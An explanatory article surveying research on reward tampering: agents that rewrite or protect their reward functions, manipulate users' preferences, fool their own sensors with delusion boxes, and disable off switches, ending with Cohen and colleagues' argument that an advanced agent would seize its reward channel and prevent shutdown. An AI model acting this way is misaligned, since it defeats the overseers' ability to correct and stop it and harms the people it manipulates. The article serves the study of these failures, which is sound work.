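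The designer relies on the agent not to walk round the user or step on the parameter tiles. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by breaking a condition under which the user hoped the function would come to match the intended one. Walking round the user breaks such a condition, so it counts as tampering even though the agent touches nothing.

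An optimal standard agent makes both parameters 1 and then collects everything, rocks and diamonds alike.

### Scoring futures by the current reward function

At step k, a standard planner maximises the rewards it expects to receive up to the last step m:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

Current-reward-function optimisation puts the present function in place of all the later ones:

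R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The agent cannot affect Θₖ, which is already set when the agent acts at step k. Changing Θ for later steps no longer raises the score directly.

Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the tampering problem, while designing the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber's solution was to judge usefulness by the current reward function. Daniel Dewey discussed related designs in 2011, as did Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring.

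Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent of this kind will not modify itself if it makes only changes that strictly increase its expected score. This leaves open whether other, equally good policies would modify the agent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) resolves most of this question by proving that, for a suitable way of valuing the future, every optimal policy essentially leaves the agent's goals alone. The result holds even for an agent that can make any change to itself at any time. The designer does not have to penalise self-modification, and such a penalty would also discourage harmless changes such as making the code run faster.

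### Foreseeing a change of objective, or ignoring it

An agent that plans with its current reward function replans at every step, using the function it has at that step. If the function changes after the agent has pushed rocks into the goal area, the agent may push them out again to make room for diamonds. This behavior is *time-inconsistent* because later decisions serve a different objective and undo earlier ones.

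The designer still has to decide how the agent should treat changes to its reward function when it plans. A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts that its later actions will optimize whichever reward function is in place at the time. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though all its later actions would optimize the current reward function.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the grid holds two rocks and one diamond, the goal area has room for all three, and 20 steps remain. An agent can deliver either the rocks or the diamond within 8 steps if it walks through the user, or within 10 if it goes around the user. If it also visits the diamond parameter's tile, it needs 12 steps, whichever it delivers. The table gives the total score each agent expects from each plan.

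| Plan | Standard | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the user | 12 × 1 = 12 | 12 × (−1) = −12 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| Walk round the user | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Walk round the user and flip the diamond parameter | 8 × 3 = 24 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 8 × 2 = 16 |

The standard agent counts the rewards it will actually receive, so it flips the parameter and delivers everything. It could also walk through the user and then flip the rock parameter. The TI-considering agent foresees that if the user corrected its reward function, it would deliver the diamond, which its current function scores at −1 per step, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects to keep collecting rocks whatever happens, so it takes the shortest route, which leads through the user. The user corrects the reward function, and the agent replans and delivers the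 diamond.

Everitt and colleagues describe the same optimal behaviours for their grid. The standard agent eventually earns an intended reward of −1 per step, the TI-considering agent −2 and the TI-ignoring agent 1. The TI-considering agent does worst because it protects a reward function that is wrong.

The TI-ignoring agent is simpler to program because it doesn't have to predict its future reward functions. For each candidate policy, it predicts the states that would follow and adds up the rewards its current reward function gives them. It takes the first action of the best policy, then repeats the process at the next step.

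The TI-considering agent works backwards from the last decision. For every combination of state and reward function possible at that point, it finds the action it would take. It then moves back one step and, for each combination there, scores the actions with that combination's reward function, taking its later choices as given. It repeats this until it reaches the present. In the example, it has to work out that a corrected agent would deliver the diamond before it can score the route through the user at −12.

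Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it. The TI-considering agent reasons this way. In its diagram, the current action affects the later reward function, which determines a later action, which affects the states that the current reward function scores. The TI-ignoring agent leaves this path out of its calculation. The idea of ignoring it comes from Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on safely interruptible agents, which plan as though interruptions would not affect their later behaviour.

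*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by contrast, concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent both uses its current utility function and anticipates the consequences of modifying itself. The TI-ignoring agent does not anticipate those consequences. But that paper was concerned with agents that abandon the goals their designers gave them, and when the original goal is mistaken, an agent that preserves it is more dangerous than one that abandons it.

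So the choice depends on whether the designer is more worried about accidents or about errors in the reward function. A TI-considering agent will protect its reward function from accidental changes. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function, but it also has no reason to avoid changing it by accident, so it will walk over a parameter tile that lies on its shortest route.

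### What the diagrams leave out

These conclusions depend on arrows that are missing from the diagrams, and Everitt and colleagues turn the missing arrows into three assumptions.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can read the function, an agent may gain by rewriting it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Both kinds of agent then have a reason to tamper, even though they evaluate the outcome with their current reward function.

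The function must also be *state-based*. It may score the state of the world at a future step but not the reward function in force at that step. If the present function awards "whatever number the reward program outputs at the time", then scoring the future by it is the same as adding up future outputs, as the standard agent does.

A TI-considering agent needs one more assumption, that its reward function is *uninformative* about how the world will change. If this assumption is false, the agent may alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it would never see its later reward functions, so it cannot expect to learn from them.

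When all three assumptions hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it, though it may accept a new function if everything optimal under the new one is also optimal under the old one. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function if that function is private and state-based. Everitt and colleagues expect many real systems to satisfy these assumptions only in part, so a designer has to judge each case. Even when the assumptions hold, either agent may have a reason to deceive its sensors.

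### Learning an objective the agent cannot influence

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but cannot prepare for them. It would start a long job today even if it had strong evidence that the user would cancel the job tomorrow. An alternative is to let the agent plan for what it will learn about its objective, but arrange the learning so that the agent's actions cannot steer the result.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent discovers. The paper's main example is a child who will ask one parent which career to aim for and adopt the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives a reward of 1.

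If the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. Suppose instead the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process *riggable*. Rigging can lead to behaviour that is bad by every goal involved. If asking the mother loses the child one point, it will still ask her, since 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking her is one point worse than asking the father under either goal alone.

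A weaker requirement is that the agent's actions do not change, on average, the reward function it will learn. Armstrong and colleagues call this unriggability and use a chess example to show that it can fail to prevent manipulation. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent earns reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. The chance of earning reward for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse holds in expectation if the set of environments that the agent considers possible is large enough.

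Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to make learning uninfluenceable. One is *direct learning*, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and whatever the user says or does as evidence about it. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, takes this approach. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the robot has to infer this from the person's behaviour.

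The robot needs a *likelihood*, a rule that gives the probability of each user action under each possible goal. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to each of two goals, rocks and diamonds, and then sees the user fetch a diamond when a rock was just as close. Suppose also that the right object is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. The user would then choose the diamond with probability e/(e + e⁻¹), or about 0.88, if diamonds were the goal, and with probability 0.12 if rocks were. The robot's confidence in diamonds therefore rises from 50% to 88%.

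In the grid with two rocks and a diamond, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user first to learn the goal. While the two goals are equally likely, delivering either kind of object is worth nothing on average. Once the learner knows the goal, it can expect 1.5 points per step.

The direct learner's diagram has no path from the agent's actions to the intended reward function. Under assumptions like the earlier three, every path from the user's data to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions, so the agent can gain only by making the data more informative. The designer usually wants this, but an agent could also get information by forcibly interrogating the user.

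Direct learning is easy to program incorrectly. A direct learner must score each simulated future by what it would have learned during that future. An agent that instead scores every simulated future by its best guess from the evidence so far is a TI-ignoring agent.

The weak point is the likelihood, which the designer has to get right in advance because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot check the likelihood against experience. A likelihood based on Boltzmann rationality assumes that the person is freely pursuing a goal, so a robot using it could mistake instructions it obtained through deception or threats for honest ones. With a wrong likelihood, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative and carry on.

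*Counterfactual reward functions* do not require a hand-written likelihood. The designer chooses a fixed, safe policy, and the agent works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed that policy. It then maximises this function, regardless of any changes to its actual reward function. In the grid, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user sets the parameters can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

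The agent must be able to learn how the user responds, and the user must respond the same way in the real and imagined cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, such as a reaction to something the agent just did. Both kinds of uninfluenceable learning can require a lot of computation.

A designer can combine the approaches by making an agent that learns its objective in an uninfluenceable way but is TI-ignoring about the learning procedure. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the procedure with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to resist.

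### When the user's preferences change

All these designs assume a single, fixed intended reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the reward function represents what a person currently wants, and an AI system's actions can change it.

In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a believer. By his original preferences, each step without them is worth 10 and each step with them is worth −100. By a believer's preferences, a step without them is worth −100 and a step with them is worth 100. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them will leave him alone if it plans two steps ahead, because converting him yields −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone yields 20. If it plans three steps ahead, it will convert him, because that yields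 −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone yields only 30.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes this incentive, and Carroll and colleagues place Everitt and colleagues' approach in this category. But Bob may already believe conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences. The system will then keep showing them to him, and if he stops believing them, it will try to persuade him again. Retraining the system on his later preferences may not help, because by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

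A system that serves a person's initial preferences can even end up changing them. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original wish encourages him, and so turns him into someone who dislikes the result. This does not contradict the path test, because the system gains nothing from Derek's change of heart, which is a side effect of making him a poet. Carroll and colleagues use a broader notion of influence, which covers any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing.

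They compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either allows undesirable influence in at least one example or is so cautious that doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy. Mathematics alone may not be able to settle the matter. They give a second example with the same structure and numbers, in which the system nudges a tired woman to exercise and she is then glad of it. Someone who condemns the influence on Bob may well approve of the nudges, but no formula based only on the rewards and transitions can distinguish the two cases.

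### Which learning algorithms behave like which agent

TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents are idealised planners. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) looked for a similar difference between ordinary learning algorithms. They studied MDPs in which the action the agent carries out may differ from the one its policy chose, for instance because a supervisor steps in or a motor is damaged.

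Q-learning's update stays the same, so it does not account for later interference. SARSA's update needs the agent's next action, which can be chosen in two ways. *Virtual SARSA* uses an action drawn from the policy, and *empirical SARSA* uses the action the agent actually carried out. Langlois and Everitt also tested an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that collect the most reward.

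In the main test, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation or in reality, and gets its choice 90% of the time. It can then complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, and the agent loses 3 points. The last column of the table follows from these values.

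| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

When the supervisor intervenes, Q-learning assigns the loss of 3 points to aborting, because the agent carried out that action. The supervisor fails to stop a few exploits while the agent is exploring, which keeps the learned value of exploiting at 3. The agent therefore keeps trying to exploit and having to abort. Empirical SARSA makes the same mistake when valuing its current action, but its value for entering reality includes the aborts that usually follow, so it learns to stay in simulation.

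The evolution strategy finds the highest-earning policy, which behaves well in simulation but exploits the flawed reward in reality. An agent that always completed the task as intended would earn 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual SARSA may be the best choices here despite earning the least, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

The same division appeared in versions of two tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone, while empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy disabled it. In the other, drinking whisky makes the agent move at random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA drank it, while the other two did not. An algorithm that ignores interference will not resist a supervisor, but it will not avoid damaging itself either.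 A designer can get the right behaviour from such an algorithm in both tasks by recording the action the drunken agent chose rather than the random move it made, so that the random moves count as part of the environment.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggested that the difference was between off-policy methods such as Q-learning and on-policy methods such as SARSA. Virtual SARSA is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but converges to the same values as Q-learning. The convergence proofs, like the theorem for ordinary Q-learning, require the agent to keep trying every action forever, which it can't do if a supervisor always blocks one of them. Empirical SARSA may also have no stable solution to converge to.

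Everitt and colleagues take these results to suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some versions of SARSA naturally TI-considering. But current-reward-function optimisation requires more than this. Q-learning ignores later interference with its *actions*, but it still learns from whatever reward arrives, which is why the Q-learning robot in the workroom learned to press the switch. To behave like the TI-ignoring agent, it would also have to learn from rewards calculated with the current reward function.

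The results also provide little information about policy-gradient methods. In a further test, an agent chose between three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment then favoured whichever options the policy had made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always chose the best option and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy put most of its weight on the worst option and earned 0.55. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, matched none of these algorithms. It divided its choices almost equally between the two better options and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

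## Tampering with what the reward function observes

An agent that scores predicted futures with its present reward function has no reason to rewrite that function, but it may still gain by feeding the function false inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Its reward function is unchanged and gives the same high reward it would give for a real arrival.

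Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing how the inputs relate to the facts that matter for the task by more than the designer meant to allow. The definition excludes harmless changes, such as a robot changing what its camera sees by turning its head.

### AIXI and the delusion box

Much of the theory concerns agents that plan perfectly, because a perfect planner will find any false input that pays. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. AIXI starts without knowing how its environment works and treats every computer program as a possible description of it. At each step it discards the programs that contradict what it has observed so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of

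2^(−length in bits)

so a program that is ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. It then uses the weighted programs to predict the results of its actions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, but it shows what a planner would do with unlimited computing power.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau give agents of this kind a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. As part of each action, the agent can send the box a program that changes what the agent observes next. The box represents any way an agent might find to control its own inputs. Ring and Orseau consider four agents.

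| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observing, as soon as possible, that it has reached a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

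The reinforcement-learning agent has to allow for the possibility that the box does not exist. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r̄ be the average reward for honest work if it does. With rewards between 0 and 1, using the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), because without a box the environment might pay the full 1. The agent therefore uses the box once

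P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent needs to be 67% sure that the box works if honest work earns 0.5, and 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach whatever level of certainty it needs.

The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with every step of delay. If the real goal is eight steps away and the box can show the right observations in three, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/32. The knowledge-seeking agent instead gains from observations that rule out possible environments. It already knows the program it sent to the box, so it learns nothing from the program's output.

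The previous kind of safeguard does not help. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only when the change is better by its present utility function, but it would also use the box, because the box raises utility without any rewriting.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code too. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent either keeps its code or becomes a trivial program that sets the box to give no reward. With its original code, the agent can get the maximum reward at every step, so it only has to keep that code. They argue that the optimal agent therefore behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code.

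They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But because such an agent pursues only knowledge, it is of little use to a designer who wants it to do a task such as cleaning floors.

### Scoring the world instead of the sensors

Bill Hibbard wanted a solution that would work for many different tasks. The proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. The agent infers a model from its past actions and observations, uses the model to estimate the hidden state of the world, and scores that state:

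u(history) = Σ_z P(z | history, model) × u(z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. Hibbard compares this with caring about one's dogs. When the dogs are out of sight, their owner can still believe they are resting in the kitchen and be glad of it. Watching a film changes what the owner sees without changing any beliefs about the dogs.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent directly observes a variable that is either true or false. A coin toss resets the variable every fourth step, and it stays the same in between. At each step, the agent guesses the variable's next value. It can also override its own observation of the variable, which gives it a delusion box.

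An agent that watches the lamp guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it is right 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5% of the time. An agent that always overrides its view is right half the time. The choice between them depends on how the designer scores the guess:

| A guess scores 1 if it matches | Watch the lamp | Always override the view |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | 0.875 | 1 |
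| The lamp in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the agent can always make itself see whatever it guessed. In the second row, the agent gains nothing by doing this and loses information about the lamp. This works only if the model includes the agent's actions, because otherwise the agent could not tell that it had caused what it saw.

This agent keeps looking because it needs information, but it has to see the lamp only once after each toss. It could override its view on the other steps without losing anything. In a world without chance events, an agent with an accurate model would not need to look at all, so it would have no reason either to avoid the box or to use it.

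In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) turn Hibbard's examples into a short general argument. They divide the state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensors and everything else. If the utility function depends only on everything else, the condition of the sensors drops out of the expected utility, so the agent cannot gain by changing it. For example, a chess agent that values winning positions on the board would try to win.

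Defining the utility function over a model of the world instead of over observations helps prevent tampering only if the designer chooses the right part of the model. The reward sensor is part of the world, so a utility function that scores the sensor's reading is also a function of the world's state, and an agent that maximises it will take over the sensor.

### Finding the task inside a learned model

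That choice is the main difficulty with Hibbard's proposal. For chess, a programmer can write the model by hand and knows which variables describe the board. An agent that works in an office or a city has to learn its model, so its variables do not exist when the designer writes the utility function.

*Model-based Utility Functions* suggests that the designer write a specification for the agent to match against its model later. For example, a utility function might assign 1 when John Smith is healthy, and include a description and photographs of him. The agent would have to find both the man and his health among the variables it had learned, and the specification could match none of them or several. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, but the examples do not test this assumption. In the lamp example, only one variable fits the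 specification, which is "the environment variable that is observed".

*Environmental goals*, an online article, gives the example of a designer who wants an apricot on a plate and gives the agent a signal of 1 when one is there. At first, the agent can get the signal only by getting the apricot, but a more capable agent has other ways to produce the signal. To prevent this with a model-based utility function, the designer would have to base the function on whatever represents the apricot in the model, not on whatever represents the signal.

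Neural networks make this harder because their internal states are opaque. As Everitt and Hutter note, someone who cannot read an agent's representation of the world will struggle to write a utility function that takes that representation as input. Some models may not even contain the variable the utility function needs. MuZero's model, for instance, predicts rewards, values and promising moves, and does not have to represent anything else.

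Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, grants that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die while drying their hair. This is a fair reply about models that predict badly, but it does not cover a model that predicts well and stores its information in a form the designer misreads.

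### Treating the reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter try to avoid writing a utility function by hand. In *value reinforcement learning*, the agent starts with many candidate utility functions and uses the rewards it receives to learn which is the true one. It then scores each outcome using its current beliefs about which function is true.

This alone does not prevent tampering. Once the agent has received a reward r in some state, the only candidates left are those that give that state a utility of r. The agent's estimate of the state's utility therefore always equals the reward it received, so the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser.

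Their chess example shows how this goes wrong. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and it has two candidate utility functions. Losing is worth −1 under the first, which is the true one and has a probability of 2/3, and 1 under the second, which has a probability of 1/3. Both give the neutral position 0. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to always read 1, the false reading rules out the first function, and the agent concludes that losing was good.

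The remedy compares two predictions that the agent can already make. One, B(r|s), is the probability that a reward of r will *arrive* in state s. The other, C(r|s), is the probability that r is the state's *true utility*, given what the agent believes about the candidates. The agent may take an action only if

B(r|s) = C(r|s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

| Action | Expected utility after learning | Prediction of a reward of 1 (B) | Probability that the utility is 1 (C) | Allowed? |
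|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, with the sensor working | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, with the sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | No |

The constraint makes the agent choose the neutral position instead of the last row. Everitt and Hutter prove that, under the constraint, the agent's expected utility always depends only on the states it will reach and its present beliefs about the candidates, so the agent gains nothing by shifting the evidence.

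The agent can still learn under this constraint. Deciding to look in the fridge should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. The constraint rules out actions that change the agent's beliefs in a predictable direction, such as looking in the fridge while holding up a picture of milk.

The constraint has the advantage of using only the agent's own probabilities, so the designer need not list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensors in the agent's representation of the world. In a small test with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state whose sensor reported the maximum. The constrained agent avoided these states, and with most settings all its permitted actions left the sensor working.

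However, the two predictions have to agree exactly whenever the sensor is working, and the designer must find candidate utility functions and starting probabilities that make them agree. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well an approximate match would work, and the predictions would rarely match exactly if an agent learned both from data. Everitt and Hutter sketch a way to derive the starting probabilities from a few states in which the sensor is known to work, and two such states were enough in their test.

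The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Over several steps, a ban on predictable changes of belief may be too weak, because it closely resembles the unriggability condition. An agent that satisfied that condition could still swap the rewards before a coin toss and then lose at chess on purpose.

### Rewards based on histories and beliefs

Everitt and colleagues returned to the problem in 2021 with causal influence diagrams, which show how an action can affect a later reward. In their example, an agent sees only four nearby tiles of a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. Whenever it visits a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view, as if someone had taped a picture to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and going to the goal area.

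If the agent and the reward function use the same camera, filling its view also makes it harder for the agent to steer. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can block that one and keep its own view clear, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

A *history-based reward* takes the whole record of actions and observations as input instead of only the latest observation. Such a function could ignore a diamond that appeared just after the agent visited the tile that makes fakes. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, then in principle there is always a history-based reward that removes the problem, because it can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the grid, the policy is to go one step up, then to the right, and then stop. A designer who knew this policy could program it directly, so the result mainly shows that the record can contain enough information.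 A useful function would have to recognise success along many routes, including ones the designer had not thought of.

A *belief-based reward* is closer to Hibbard's idea. A planning agent usually keeps a summary of its history, called its belief state, to predict what it will observe next. The summary might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function takes this summary as input, and observations matter only because they keep the summary accurate.

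This changes what the workroom robot does if its switch feeds the camera a picture of a spotless floor. Pressing the switch was worth 27 when the reward function took the picture as input. With a belief-based reward, pressing is worth nothing, because a robot that remembers pressing the switch still believes the floor is dirty, so the robot cleans instead.

But this works only if the belief state keeps track of the dirt. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the real floor only if the floor can affect what the robot will see. If the switch permanently replaces the camera's picture, the robot can predict every later picture without tracking the dirt. The diamond example avoids this problem because the agent can clear its view again. A fifth fake removes all the others, and the agent then sees the real diamonds.

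The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly, and a change to the predictive model can alter what that state means. Suppose the belief state is a pair of numbers, and the model represents 90% confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1). A reward function that returns the first number rewards cleaning. After more training, the model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then reward the robot for being confident that the floor is dirty. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a utility function of this kind depends on the whole history, because the agent infers its model from that history.

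The agent's objective can therefore change over time, and the two ways of planning for a change in the reward function also apply here. A TI-considering agent expects its later self to follow the new meaning, so it may try to stop the training or update the reward function to match the new model. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current model will stay in use. It has no incentive to influence the model, provided the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The designer would then have to recheck the reward function whenever the model changed.

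Even with a fixed model, the agent can exploit a reward function that assigns the wrong rewards to its beliefs. Suppose a robot's belief state contains the probability of dirt in view and the probability of dirt under the rug, and its reward is 1 minus the first probability. The robot sweeps the dirt under the rug, correctly believes (0, 1), and receives the full reward. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the robot has not deceived itself or its sensors. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in the agent leaving its model alone, because its belief states then keep a stable meaning and a designer could in principle learn to interpret them.

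### Agents that can reach their own parts

AIXI's mathematics places the agent outside its environment, but a real agent's sensors, memory and code are part of the world it acts on. Researchers call such an agent *embedded*. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) studies agents that can reach some of these parts but not all.

They ran simulations with AIXIjs, a program that approximates AIXI by sampling possible futures instead of considering all of them. The agent moves around a grid, pays a small cost for each move, and looks for a dispenser that sometimes gives a reward. One blue tile lets it interfere with itself. In four versions of the test, the tile did the following:

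- set the reward signal to the largest number the software allowed, roughly 10¹⁶
- changed the reward function so that every state earned the maximum
- replaced everything the agent observed with reward dispensers
- changed how the agent's observations depend on the world, so that every location appeared to contain a dispenser

Simulated agents used the tile in all four versions. In the last two, the tile changes the agent's observations, which increases its reward only if the reward depends on those observations rather than directly on the state of the world. Agents that looked only a short way ahead sometimes missed the tile, while those that looked far enough ahead used it consistently.

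The agents knew the layout of the grid from the start, except for the dispenser's location. The simulations therefore show what a planner does with an exploit that is already in its model, but not how an agent would discover one.

Majha and colleagues also warn that an agent with belief-based rewards might tamper with its own beliefs. An agent rewarded for believing that a room is tidy might find where this belief is stored in memory and edit it, or change the code that updates its beliefs. They leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability would have any reason to do this.

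Whether the agent benefits from editing the memory location depends on how it scores its plans. If it scores them by what it predicts the location will contain, editing the location raises the score. If it uses its current model to estimate how tidy the room will be, editing doesn't raise the score, because the model predicts an untidy room and a false entry in memory. The TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards plans in the second way.

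### The hypothesis that the sensor is the goal

These remedies rely on the agent learning, or the designer specifying, that reward represents something in the world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent will also consider the possibility that reward is only the signal itself.

Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent has to learn what its reward depends on, and two models fit its experience equally well. The reward equals the number on the box in the *distal* model and the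 number the camera records in the *proximal* model.

The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment can refute the proximal model, because the reward always comes through the camera. The agent's best plan is then to control what the camera sees for as long as possible and to stop anyone from interfering.

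The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming prior bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs little.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
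6. An advanced agent will beat less capable opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

The opponents in the last assumption are people. The agent could always use more energy to make its reward slightly more secure, but people need energy to grow food. A University of Oxford summary, *future ai could present a serious danger to humans*, describes the result as a competition for resources that people would lose. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

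The second and fourth assumptions are easier to judge with numbers. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and a test loses at most one point of reward. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability p and has N steps left, testing is worthwhile when p × 0.4 × N is more than 1 (ignoring any reward lost in gaining control). With a million steps left, a probability just over 1 in 400,000 is enough. With five steps left, the probability must be over 1 in 2. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not behave as the argument predicts. Cohen has also designed an agent that breaks the second assumption, but does not expect ordinary progress in the field to produce one.

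Most of the dispute concerns the third assumption. For an agent that plays only chess, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a model that includes the Earth, a computer and the people who run it. Cohen agrees that such an agent would never test the second model. But an agent that works in the real world needs a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

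One of the podcast's hosts suggested teaching the agent that the camera's number is sometimes wrong by covering the camera during training and marking those rewards as false, for example with a button. Cohen replied that the proximal model would still fit with a small amendment, in which reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button. Marking false rewards in several different ways might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent disregards it, and Cohen would like to see research on this.

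The same issue arises in value reinforcement learning. Everitt and Hutter point out that a utility function defined as "whatever the sensor reports" always fits the evidence, whether or not the sensor is working. They hope the agent gives this hypothesis too little prior probability for it to matter. Their proposal and Cohen and colleagues' warning both depend on how much weight an advanced agent's prior gives to the hypothesis, and neither group measured that weight in a trained system.

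Another objection is that the agent could set the reward value in its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that people would notice and shut the agent down, so a far-sighted agent would also have to prevent the shutdown to keep its reward. For the same reason, Cohen doubts that an agent too weak to take control would try anything that looked bad, so people could not tell from a weaker agent's good behaviour which of the two models it had learned.

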